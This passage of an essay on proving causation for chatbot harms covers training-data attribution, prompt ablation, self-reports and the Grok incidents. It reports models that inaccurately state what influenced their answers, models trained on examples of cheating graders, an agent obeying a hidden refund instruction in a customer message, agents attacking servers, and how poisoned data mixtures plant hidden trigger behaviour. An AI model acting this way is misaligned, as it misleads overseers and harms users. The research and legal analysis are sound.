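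Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and θ<sub>−z</sub> is the parameters it would have had without z. The number of training examples is n. The investigator chooses f, the behaviour to explain, such as the probability of the fatal answer. The left side is then how much that probability would have changed if z had been missing.

On the right, ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z, a score for how badly the model predicts that example. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, which indicates how hard z pulled on each parameter. ∇f is the same kind of list for the behaviour. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves as the parameters change. Where it curves gently, the other examples do little to hold the parameters in place, so a single example can move them far. Multiplying by H<sup>−1</sup>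 accounts for this. The T means that matching entries in the two lists are multiplied and the results added.

A model with one parameter shows how the formula works. It learns the number of days between doses from ten leaflets. Nine give seven days, and one wrongly gives one day. If the loss is half the squared error, the model learns the average, 6.4 days. ∇f and H both equal 1, so the formula predicts that removing the wrong leaflet would raise the answer by (6.4 − 1)/10, or 0.54 days. Retraining would actually raise it by 0.6, to seven days. The estimate is 10 percent too low because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and removing one leaflet in ten is a large change. With one wrong leaflet in 1,000, the error falls to about 0.1 percent.

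This is much harder for a language model, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For 52 billion parameters that makes about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries, far more than anyone could store. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found an approximation that let them study models of that size. Earlier work had stopped at hundreds of millions of parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes how they traced a model's stated wish not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". In the largest model, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AI. A small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage had much.

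The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is true of a language model. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that, in deep networks, influence functions approximate something other than the effect of removing a training example. The results also depend on the model's size and training settings. A defendant's lawyer could use both findings to challenge evidence based on influence functions.

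### When removing any one item changes nothing

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided the approximation by building image generators from which they could remove a picture completely. Each generator averages the predictions of a set of smaller models. Every training image has a unique code that determines which of the smaller models train on it. To remove an image, they switched off every smaller model that had trained on it. Because no two images share a code, at least one remaining model has trained on each of the other images. Twenty smaller models provide enough codes for 184,756 images, so twenty training runs can replace more than 100,000.

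Researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. For each generated picture, they removed each training image in turn, kept the random starting noise the same, and recorded the largest change any removal caused. This maximum shrank steadily as the training set grew. The same happened when they removed all photographs of one person or all works by one artist. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing everything by the painter Robert Campin noticeably altered a picture that resembled one of his. In a model trained on 50,000, the training image closest to one generated picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

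Dai and Gifford call this *attribution decay*. To check that their unusual design hadn't produced it, they trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch, leaving out one image each time, and found the same decline between 256 and 1,024 images. The decline also persisted when they removed a fixed proportion of the data, so it isn't only because one image is a smaller share of a larger collection.

Nobody has run an equally exact test on large language models, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether they behave the same way. Dai and Gifford suspect that other kinds of model do, because they think the cause is repetition in the data. If many images contain the same information, the model does not depend on any one of them. But roughly one output in a million from large image generators nearly copies a training image, and may well be traceable to it. A chatbot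 that repeated a leaflet's odd wording exactly might be a similar case.

In MIT's account, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. As a legal argument, this has the same flaw as the but-for test in the case of the two merging fires. In the earlier example, 200 web pages gave a wrong dosing schedule, and any 150 of them would have been enough. Removing one page changes nothing, but if all 200 had been removed, the patient would probably have lived. The experiment shows that no single page was necessary, which doesn't mean the data had no effect, and the NESS test still counts every page as a cause.

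Dai and Gifford accept that investigators may be able to attribute an output to a larger group of items. But the result then depends on how the items are grouped. If one publisher wrote 51 of the 200 pages, removing its work leaves 149, which is too few, so that publisher is a but-for cause. If two publishers wrote 50 pages each, both avoid liability, because removing either one's work leaves 150 pages, which is enough. But if they merged before the trial, the new company would be liable for those same pages.

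Measuring a group's effect takes less computation than it used to. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, starts from the finished model and uses a short extra round of training to remove the influence of a group of images, instead of training a new model without them. A court could ask for the effect of all 200 wrong pages together, but it would still have to divide the loss among their authors. It could do so by number of pages, much as California divided liability for DES by sales, but only if the pages had roughly equal influence.

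### Rankings that depend on the question

A court might instead ask an expert to rank the documents by influence. Two experts can give different rankings even if neither makes any error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, demonstrated this with a classifier of clothing images that was simple enough for them to calculate exact effects. Before ranking anything, an expert has to make three choices, which for the clinic's chatbot might look like this:

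| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| What to measure | The score the model gives the wrong dose, or its lead over the right dose |
| How to change the data | Remove the leaflet, or give it slightly more weight |
| How the model responds | Retrain it fully, or adjust it by one further step of training |

Li and colleagues changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, a standard measure that is 1 if two rankings put every pair of examples in the same order and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Changing what they measured gave values from 1.000 down to 0.408. At 0.408, the rankings agree on about 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Changing how they altered the data gave values between 0.980 and 0.771. Changing how the model was assumed to respond lowered tau to 0.043 in one comparison, which is hardly better than chance.

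The experts are answering different questions, so faster computers won't remove this kind of disagreement, but the law can settle some of it. An expert applying the but-for test should measure fatal doses and retrain the model fully. Full retraining is more expensive, but the cheaper methods mostly estimate the effect of a tiny change to the data, which no family's claim depends on.

The methods that need less computation also disagree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve of them on language models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients (as influence functions are), the model's internal states, similarity of meaning, and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on five tasks each and had every method score 1,000 documents per model. Methods from the same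 family often agreed about which of two documents mattered more, but methods from different families agreed poorly on every model. One method's scores predicted another family's choice between two documents no more than 65 percent of the time, except when the two families were shared words and similarity of meaning.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. In a lawsuit, this can happen without bad faith, because the publisher and the fine-tuning firm will each hire an expert who sincerely believes in a method that clears their client. Schoenegger and Roth's study didn't test which methods are right, so it can't help a judge choose between them.

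A judge could make both experts name their methods before they see any results, and then have each method tested on a planted mistake. Engineers would add some leaflets containing a known false statement to the training data, train the model again and see whether each method finds them. The test would also need a control. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used rewards to strengthen a small language model's habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", and then tried to trace the habit to the training attempts that had earned the extra reward. Several standard methods did more than four times as well as chance. But a control that ignored the habit and ranked training steps only by how strongly they had changed the model matched or beat the best of them in two of three runs. This is one researcher's work on one small model, but the control is easy to run, and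 a method that can't beat it gives little evidence about which training data caused a behaviour.

### Searching one's own data

Attribution works better when a firm searches its own fine-tuning data, because the firm can remove the suspicious examples, retrain the model and see whether it improves. Several studies from 2026 did this for *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad material, such as wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

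Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They used influence functions to rank the examples, removed a fifth of them and trained again, repeating each experiment twelve times with different random settings:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
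| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The ranking contains real information, since a random choice had almost no effect, but it would be poor evidence against a supplier. Suppose one company had sold the firm the most influential fifth of the data. Without that fifth, the model would have given about 40 bad answers for every 45 it actually gave, so the chance that any particular bad answer depended on the company's data is about one in nine. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities would have to find for the company. A company that had sold the least influential fifth could even argue that its bad advice made the model behave better.

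The reason is again repetition. Training on a random 5 percent of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. Dai and Gifford found something similar in images, although Paulo and colleagues measured average behaviour, not whether a particular answer would have changed. They also found that the most influential examples differ from one model to another. A publisher can't know in advance which of its documents will do the most damage, so a court's finding about one model would give the next publisher little guidance beyond not to sell bad advice.

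Attribution is more useful for datasets that mix good and bad examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on four such mixtures, one containing bad medical advice. They measured each example's influence on a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", instead of on one particular answer. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait on all four datasets. A simplified version of the method took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, and often worked about as well. At those speeds, the fine-tuning firm could search its 6,000 leaflets in under six minutes instead of nearly two hours.

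Li and colleagues had an even clearer success. They fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared in a certain context. The model then gave the planted answer 80.9 percent of the time. Their best method flagged 500 examples, about 420 of which were bad. Retraining without the flagged examples cut the rate to 5.3 percent, almost as low as removing all 500 bad ones did. The same method did no better than chance when they used it to explain the model's reasoning instead of its final answer, so the choice of what to measure matters in practice too.

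About 80 of the 500 flagged examples were harmless. This hardly matters to the firm, which loses some good questions but gets a much safer model. But if each flag were an accusation against a supplier, about one in six would be false.

Removing influential examples doesn't always work. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the examples that most affected whether a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In each of four models, they changed 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the models' behaviour much more, and also had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. These results may differ from those of the bad-advice studies because of the data. A method can find many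 relevant examples in a set that consists largely of bad advice, whereas the examples that teach a habit like caution are probably scattered through an ordinary fine-tuning set.

Rewriting a document is also closer than deleting it to what a court should imagine, because a careful publisher would still have printed its leaflet about the weekly drug, but with the right schedule. The fairest experiment therefore replaces the wrong leaflet with a corrected one and trains the model again, which may reveal an effect that deletion would miss. But the replacement has to be what a careful publisher would have written. Luo and colleagues wrote answers designed to teach the behaviour they were studying, so their experiment shows how much an example could teach a model rather than how much the original taught it.

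The firm may not need attribution if it knows what kind of mistake to look for. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, an off-the-shelf classifier of harmful text separated the two almost perfectly. The fine-tuning firm's $5,000 check is even simpler. Influence functions are more useful when a model misbehaves and nobody can see anything wrong with the data.

### Harm that comes from a mixture

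All these methods start from a finished model, but a supplier that wants to know whether its data is safe has to test it before anyone combines it with other data. Such a test can give a false sense of safety. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass on traits to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and it never answered Michael in German.

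Next the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never answered anyone else in German. The extra training time can't explain this, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect. Even training on twenty times as many lists of the original kind, without the ordinary ones, produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

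Clarke and colleagues think the ordinary lists work by contrast. In the first 5,000, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always appear together. Training links the German mostly to the task, which is absent from normal conversation, so nobody notices. The ordinary lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple model:

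L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q × n<sub>c</sub>))

L is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the name, n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples, and n<sub>c</sub> is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3 percent with no clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching examples. These figures are close to the measured 0 and 72 percent, but the researchers didn't derive the constants independently. The formula also doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poisoned data sometimes works by itself.

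The effect extends to more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained a model on 970 examples of an assistant cheating on how its work was graded, each with a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When the researchers replaced four fifths of the bad examples with harmless ones that had an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7 percent.

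These models were small and the researchers built the bad data deliberately, so nobody knows how often such mixtures arise by accident. The law of causation still handles them badly. Suppose one supplier sells the poisoned lists and another sells the clean ones. If either had sold nothing, the model would hardly ever have answered in German, so both are but-for causes. An expert who removed one supplier's data at a time could appear to prove that the clean lists were to blame. A negligence rule would protect the supplier of the clean lists, because it did nothing careless. But the supplier of the poisoned lists could also say, perhaps honestly, that it had tested them and found them harmless.

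Only the firm that combines the data can test the combination. If suppliers were liable only for data that is dangerous by itself, and the combining firm could avoid liability by showing that each supplier's data had passed its tests, the victim would bear the loss. Making the combining firm liable for harm from the combination gives it a reason to test the finished model, whatever its suppliers have promised about their data.

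### What proof against a supplier would take

The firm can afford a fairly convincing experiment if the model is fine-tuned. Influence scores can narrow the search, and retraining can then provide the evidence. At $500 a run, the firm could train the model twelve times with the publisher's original leaflets and twelve times with corrected ones, for $12,000, then put the patient's question to every version many times. If the versions trained on the original leaflets recommended a daily dose in 30 of every 100 replies, and those trained on the corrected leaflets did so in only 3, about nine in ten of the fatal answers depended on the original leaflets. That would satisfy a court that decides on the balance of probabilities.

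With ten suppliers, testing each one separately would take 132 runs and cost $66,000, because all ten comparisons can share the same twelve original models. Even with some allowance for the experts' time, that is much less than the $300,000 inquiry in the first clinic example. But testing suppliers one at a time misses effects that depend on a combination of their data. Training twelve models for every combination would take 12,288 runs and cost about $6.1 million, so the experts would have to choose which combinations to try.

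The experiment is possible only if the firm has kept the starting model, the exact training data and the training settings, and knows which supplier each document came from. These records cost little to keep but may be impossible to reconstruct after a death. As with the logs under the European presumptions, a firm is more likely to keep them if it would bear the loss without them.

None of this works for the underlying general-purpose model. Its developer can't afford to retrain it, a single page probably has too little influence to matter, and outsiders rarely have the training data. A claim against someone who wrote one of the 200 wrong pages would therefore almost certainly fail on causation, even if the law otherwise allowed it.

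The developer is in a different position because it collected all 200 pages. A court can ask whether a filter that compared drug information with official sources would have caught most of them, and whether the model would then have given the right dose. It doesn't have to determine which page taught the model the wrong schedule. A developer can estimate how the filter would have changed the model's answer by training a much smaller model with and without it. That would be imperfect evidence, since large models can learn differently from small ones, but it would test a precaution the developer could have taken.

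## Tracing a model's behaviour to its prompts

Testing a prompt is much cheaper than testing training data, because nobody has to train the model again. The fine-tuning firm would have to spend $12,000 on computing to compare the effects of training on its original leaflets and on corrected ones. To test the clinic's line "always give a specific dose", an expert deletes it from the system prompt, leaves everything else unchanged and asks the same model the patient's question. At a cent per reply, 1,000 replies with the line and 1,000 without it cost $20. The expert can also read the whole prompt, whereas commercial services don't disclose their training data, as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*.

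### The probability that one line caused the answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the chatbot recommends the fatal daily dose in 60 of 1,000 reruns with the clinic's line in place, and in 15 of 1,000 without it. Of every 60 fatal answers, about 15 would have come anyway and 45 depended on the line. The *probability of causation*, meaning the chance that the line made the difference to the answer this patient received, is:

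(60 − 15) / 60 = 75%

That meets the civil standard of more likely than not, as would any line in the prompt that more than doubled the rate of fatal answers. The evidence is also better than in most drug cases, because the expert can repeat this patient's own conversation instead of relying on what happened to other patients.

The 75 percent is a minimum, and is exact only if the line never prevented a fatal answer. If it sometimes did, the line would have stopped some of the 15 fatal answers in the second set, so more than 45 of the 60 depended on it.

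Chance also affects the result. With 1,000 reruns of each version, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 86 percent, so even the low end meets the court's standard. With the same rates but only 200 reruns of each, the interval runs from 13 to 93 percent, which proves very little. The extra reruns cost $16, so an expert has no good excuse for stopping at 200.

As with the leaflets, replacing the line with a careful version is fairer than deleting it. The clinic might have written "tell patients who have missed doses to phone us". If the chatbot gives the fatal answer in only 3 of 1,000 reruns with this replacement, the probability rises to 95 percent. The two sides should agree on the replacement before either sees any results.

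The expert can run the same test on the patient's message. Without the message, the chatbot has nothing to answer and none of the 1,000 replies is harmful, so the probability that the message caused the death is 100 percent. The two figures add up to 175 percent because the 45 fatal answers that needed both the line and the message count towards both.

They therefore can't be used as shares of fault. Scaling them down to total 100 would assign 57 percent of the fault to the patient for asking a sensible question. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) found the same double counting in a simulated AI agent that failed only if two of its steps both went wrong. Testing one step at a time attributed more than the total effect to the two steps combined. Shapley values, which avoid this, attributed 0.44 and 0.45 to them, out of a true total of 0.91.

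### Searching a long prompt

An expert who doesn't know which line to suspect can remove each part of the prompt in turn and measure how much the output changes. This method, called *context attribution*, is more reliable than reading the prompt and picking out the worst-sounding line. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a user asks how long a jigsaw puzzle will take and tells the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model ignored that instruction in all five of its sampled replies, even though it looks like an obvious cause of any wrong answer.

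Removing each line of an 80-line system prompt in turn and running the conversation 1,000 times without it would cost about $800. But with 80 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about four harmless lines will appear by chance to have caused the behaviour. The expert should retest the lines that appear responsible with fresh samples before blaming anyone.

Some chatbots also read long documents before they answer, and the expert may want a score for every word in them. A prompt of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would need 50,000 runs, even with only one per token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate all the scores together. Their algorithm calculates how the output would respond if the model paid slightly less attention to random combinations of tokens, and works out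 from this what deleting each one would do. It then tests the most uncertain tokens directly. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to:

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. At an error of 0.01 it gives about 215, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm using the same kind of information can do better by more than a constant factor. Their guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens matter little. Their experiments used a small model with about a billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so the developer could use it but the patient's family couldn't, unless the developer published the model or a court ordered access.

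Removal tests fail when the model has already learned the same information from its training data. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned models on documents and then put passages from them in the prompt. A passage that supported the answer could score close to zero, because the model would have given the same answer without it. With one Llama model, they compared how four well-known methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the before and after rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical.

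This is the same problem as the two merging fires. In the version of the clinic case with the typing error, an expert who deletes the typed schedule will see almost no change in the model's behaviour, because the model also learned the schedule from the leaflets. The clinic will then say that its error was harmless. To show the combined effect of the two mistakes, the expert must also correct the leaflets and fine-tune the model again, which brings back the higher cost.

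### Asking the model why it answered as it did

Asking the chatbot for its reasons would be easier still, but its answers may be wrong. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok gave users several explanations, from technical bugs to the platform's policy on hateful conduct. Musk replied that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", RTHK reported in *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025).

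A suspension happens outside the model, so perhaps nobody should have expected a good answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report what influenced their own answers, which is closer to what a court would want. They gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each reply by naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four reruns.

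Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10 percent and GPT-6.1-sol in 17 percent. The other two named it more often, but also when it had made no difference:

| Model | Named a suggestion that changed the answer | Named a suggestion that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
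| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

A company could therefore badly mislead a court with a transcript in which its model says it relied on nothing in the prompt. However, wrong suggestions influenced the models in at most 12 percent of cases, even on questions about common misconceptions.

Training helps with some of this. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on its own replies, keeping the reasoning and the answer but rewriting the final statement to match what the reruns had shown. In the main test, one model with eight billion parameters had mentioned none of the influential suggestions. After training, it missed 14 percent of them and wrongly credited 14 percent of those that hadn't mattered. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.50. Training a model to acknowledge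 the suggestion in its reasoning didn't make it do so in the answer that users see.

The improvement hardly extended to system prompts. When the suggested answer came as a note in the system prompt, which the training hadn't covered, the same model's score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. A court would care most about system prompts, because that is where the clinic's instruction was. But the result may not carry over exactly, since the notes stated an answer, while the clinic's line told the chatbot how to reply. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people in high-stakes settings also rerun the model without each piece of information. This costs $20, so a court has little reason to rely on the model's own account alone.

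### What outsiders could check about Grok

In 2025 xAI publicly blamed a changed prompt for Grok's behaviour at least three times. In February Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). In May Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 am on 14 May. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI blamed the same change when Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. It isn't obvious that an instruction about South Africa would have that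 effect. xAI could have supported its claim by asking Grok about the number of Jews killed many times, with and without the change, and publishing the results.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was more detailed this time. xAI said that an update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, so an expert would use this method on the clinic's prompt. xAI named three lines. The first said that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", the second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging.

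xAI didn't say how often Grok had produced such replies with and without each line, so nobody else can calculate a probability of causation. It also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase quoted by KOST 103.5 in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If xAI meant that the update hadn't altered the model, that may well be true. But removing a line can't show that the model didn't contribute, just as removing the clinic's line can't clear the leaflets.

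Before xAI published its explanation, other people had offered different ones. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. All three explanations could be right, because the lines, the users' posts and the model's training may each have been a but-for cause. One test would be to give the same lines and posts to another company's model. If it replied politely, that would be evidence that Grok's training had contributed.

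Outsiders could check parts of xAI's account because the company had begun publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the published versions. The public record of Grok's prompts was therefore incomplete when people needed it. This doesn't prove that xAI's account was false, since the old instructions may have been stored elsewhere.

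The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's interface for programmers, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, which runs without those prompts, answered more neutrally. This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's political answers, but it doesn't test xAI's explanation of 8 July. To test that, an outsider would need the complete prompt, the threads Grok was replying to and the model as it was that day.

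A victim could sue xAI whichever explanation was right, because xAI both trained Grok and wrote its instructions. In the clinic case, the developer would save up to $10 million by persuading a court that only the prompt was at fault. Developers also have a practical reason to prefer that explanation, since deleting three lines from a prompt takes minutes and changing a model's training may take months. Outsiders usually can't check the explanation because they can't see the prompt. In April 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products.

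### The records a replay needs

In the clinic case, no single party is likely to hold everything an expert needs:

| Record | Who probably holds it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | The fine-tuning firm, or the developer if it hosts the model | A newer version may have lost the fault |
| The full system prompt on that day | The clinic | Nobody can remove a line they can't find |
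| The whole conversation | The clinic, or the company that hosts its chatbot | Earlier messages may have shaped the answer |
| Documents and tool results the model received | The clinic or an outside service | A drug database may have changed since |
| Settings, such as how much randomness to allow | Whoever ran the model | The rate of fatal answers may differ |

Even with all of these, the expert may not get the same answer twice. Shah explains that a hosted model's answers can vary even with the randomness turned off, because tiny rounding differences depend on how many other users' requests the computer is processing. A local model with a fixed random seed, running one request at a time, repeated its answers exactly. This variation hardly matters for the clinic's chatbot, since the test compares rates over 1,000 replies.

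Storing the text of a million conversations, at 20 kilobytes each, takes 20 gigabytes and costs less than a dollar a month. Privacy is a bigger concern, because these are medical conversations that a thief could steal or an employee could read. If the developer hosts the model, the clinic can't keep a copy, and the developer may retire it before the family sues. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A clinic could also ask for a contract that gives it access to retired versions for a few years, although a small clinic may not get one.

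The law requires little of this. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months, but lawmakers have delayed that part of the Act. It also doesn't explicitly require an ordinary high-risk system to log its full prompt or the model's version, and six months may pass before a family finds a lawyer. The European duty to disclose evidence doesn't help if the records were never made or have been deleted, because a company only has to hand over what it still has.

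No general American law requires companies to keep chatbot conversations, but a company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records after that, a federal court can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company therefore takes fairly little legal risk by routinely deleting conversations before anyone complains. OpenAI, for example, normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, although a court hearing a copyright case made it keep such conversations for several months in 2025.

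The clinic would benefit from this gap. If it overwrites its system prompt without saving old versions, the family may never be able to show that the line was there. A better law would require each firm to keep the records under its control for as long as victims can sue, and would let the court presume causation against a firm that didn't. The clinic would then be responsible if the prompt was missing, and the developer if the model was.

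### Long conversations and agent runs

Replays become less reliable when the model's answer affects what happens next. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of the chatbot's replies in a finished conversation, then feeds the chatbot the messages the user actually sent afterwards. This can show how one bad reply influenced the chatbot's later ones. But it can't show what the user might have written after a better reply, which is what a jury in the suicide cases would most need to know.

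With agents, the first difficulty is finding the step to test. In Shah's example, a shop's customer-service agent reads a message that contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, sends the money and writes a confirmation. Sending the money only carries out the earlier decision. On one benchmark, language models that read records of an agent's steps correctly identify the decisive step only about 14 percent of the time.

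Shah's method reruns the agent many times from each step. Rerunning from an irrelevant early step also gives the agent another chance at the decisive one, so the early step seems to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which another attempt would still change the outcome. The method found the right step in small artificial examples where Shah had planted the cause. This is encouraging, but the examples are far from real agent runs.

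The environment must also return to its earlier state. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 moments from agent tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each moment five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a language model. The five runs always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once that was restored too, every run matched the original.

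None of these differences changed a task's final result, so the experiment doesn't show that replays usually mislead. But an opposing expert who restores the same files and gets the same answer has confirmed very little, because a replay can differ from the original and still reach the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how closely a replay matches the original before drawing conclusions from it, and a court could demand the same.

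An expert can also create a situation that could never have happened. If an agent deleted a customer's files by mistake, and the expert removes the mistake from its written record but leaves the files deleted, the agent will be confused. The expert has to restore the files too, which is possible in a test environment but not for most of the outside world. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, since nobody can repeat a payment 1,000 times to see what the recipient does. The servers that OpenAI's agents attacked at Hugging Face have also surely changed since July.

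Cost is again a problem. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps and a full run costs $50. Rerunning the task 100 times from each step would cost $5 million, since on average half the run would remain. With hundreds of agents reacting to one another, there are far too many possible combinations to test. The expert can still change the instructions or permissions that the agents started with and run the whole task 100 times in a fresh test environment. At $50 a run, that costs $5,000 for each version, and a careful company could have done it before deploying the agents.
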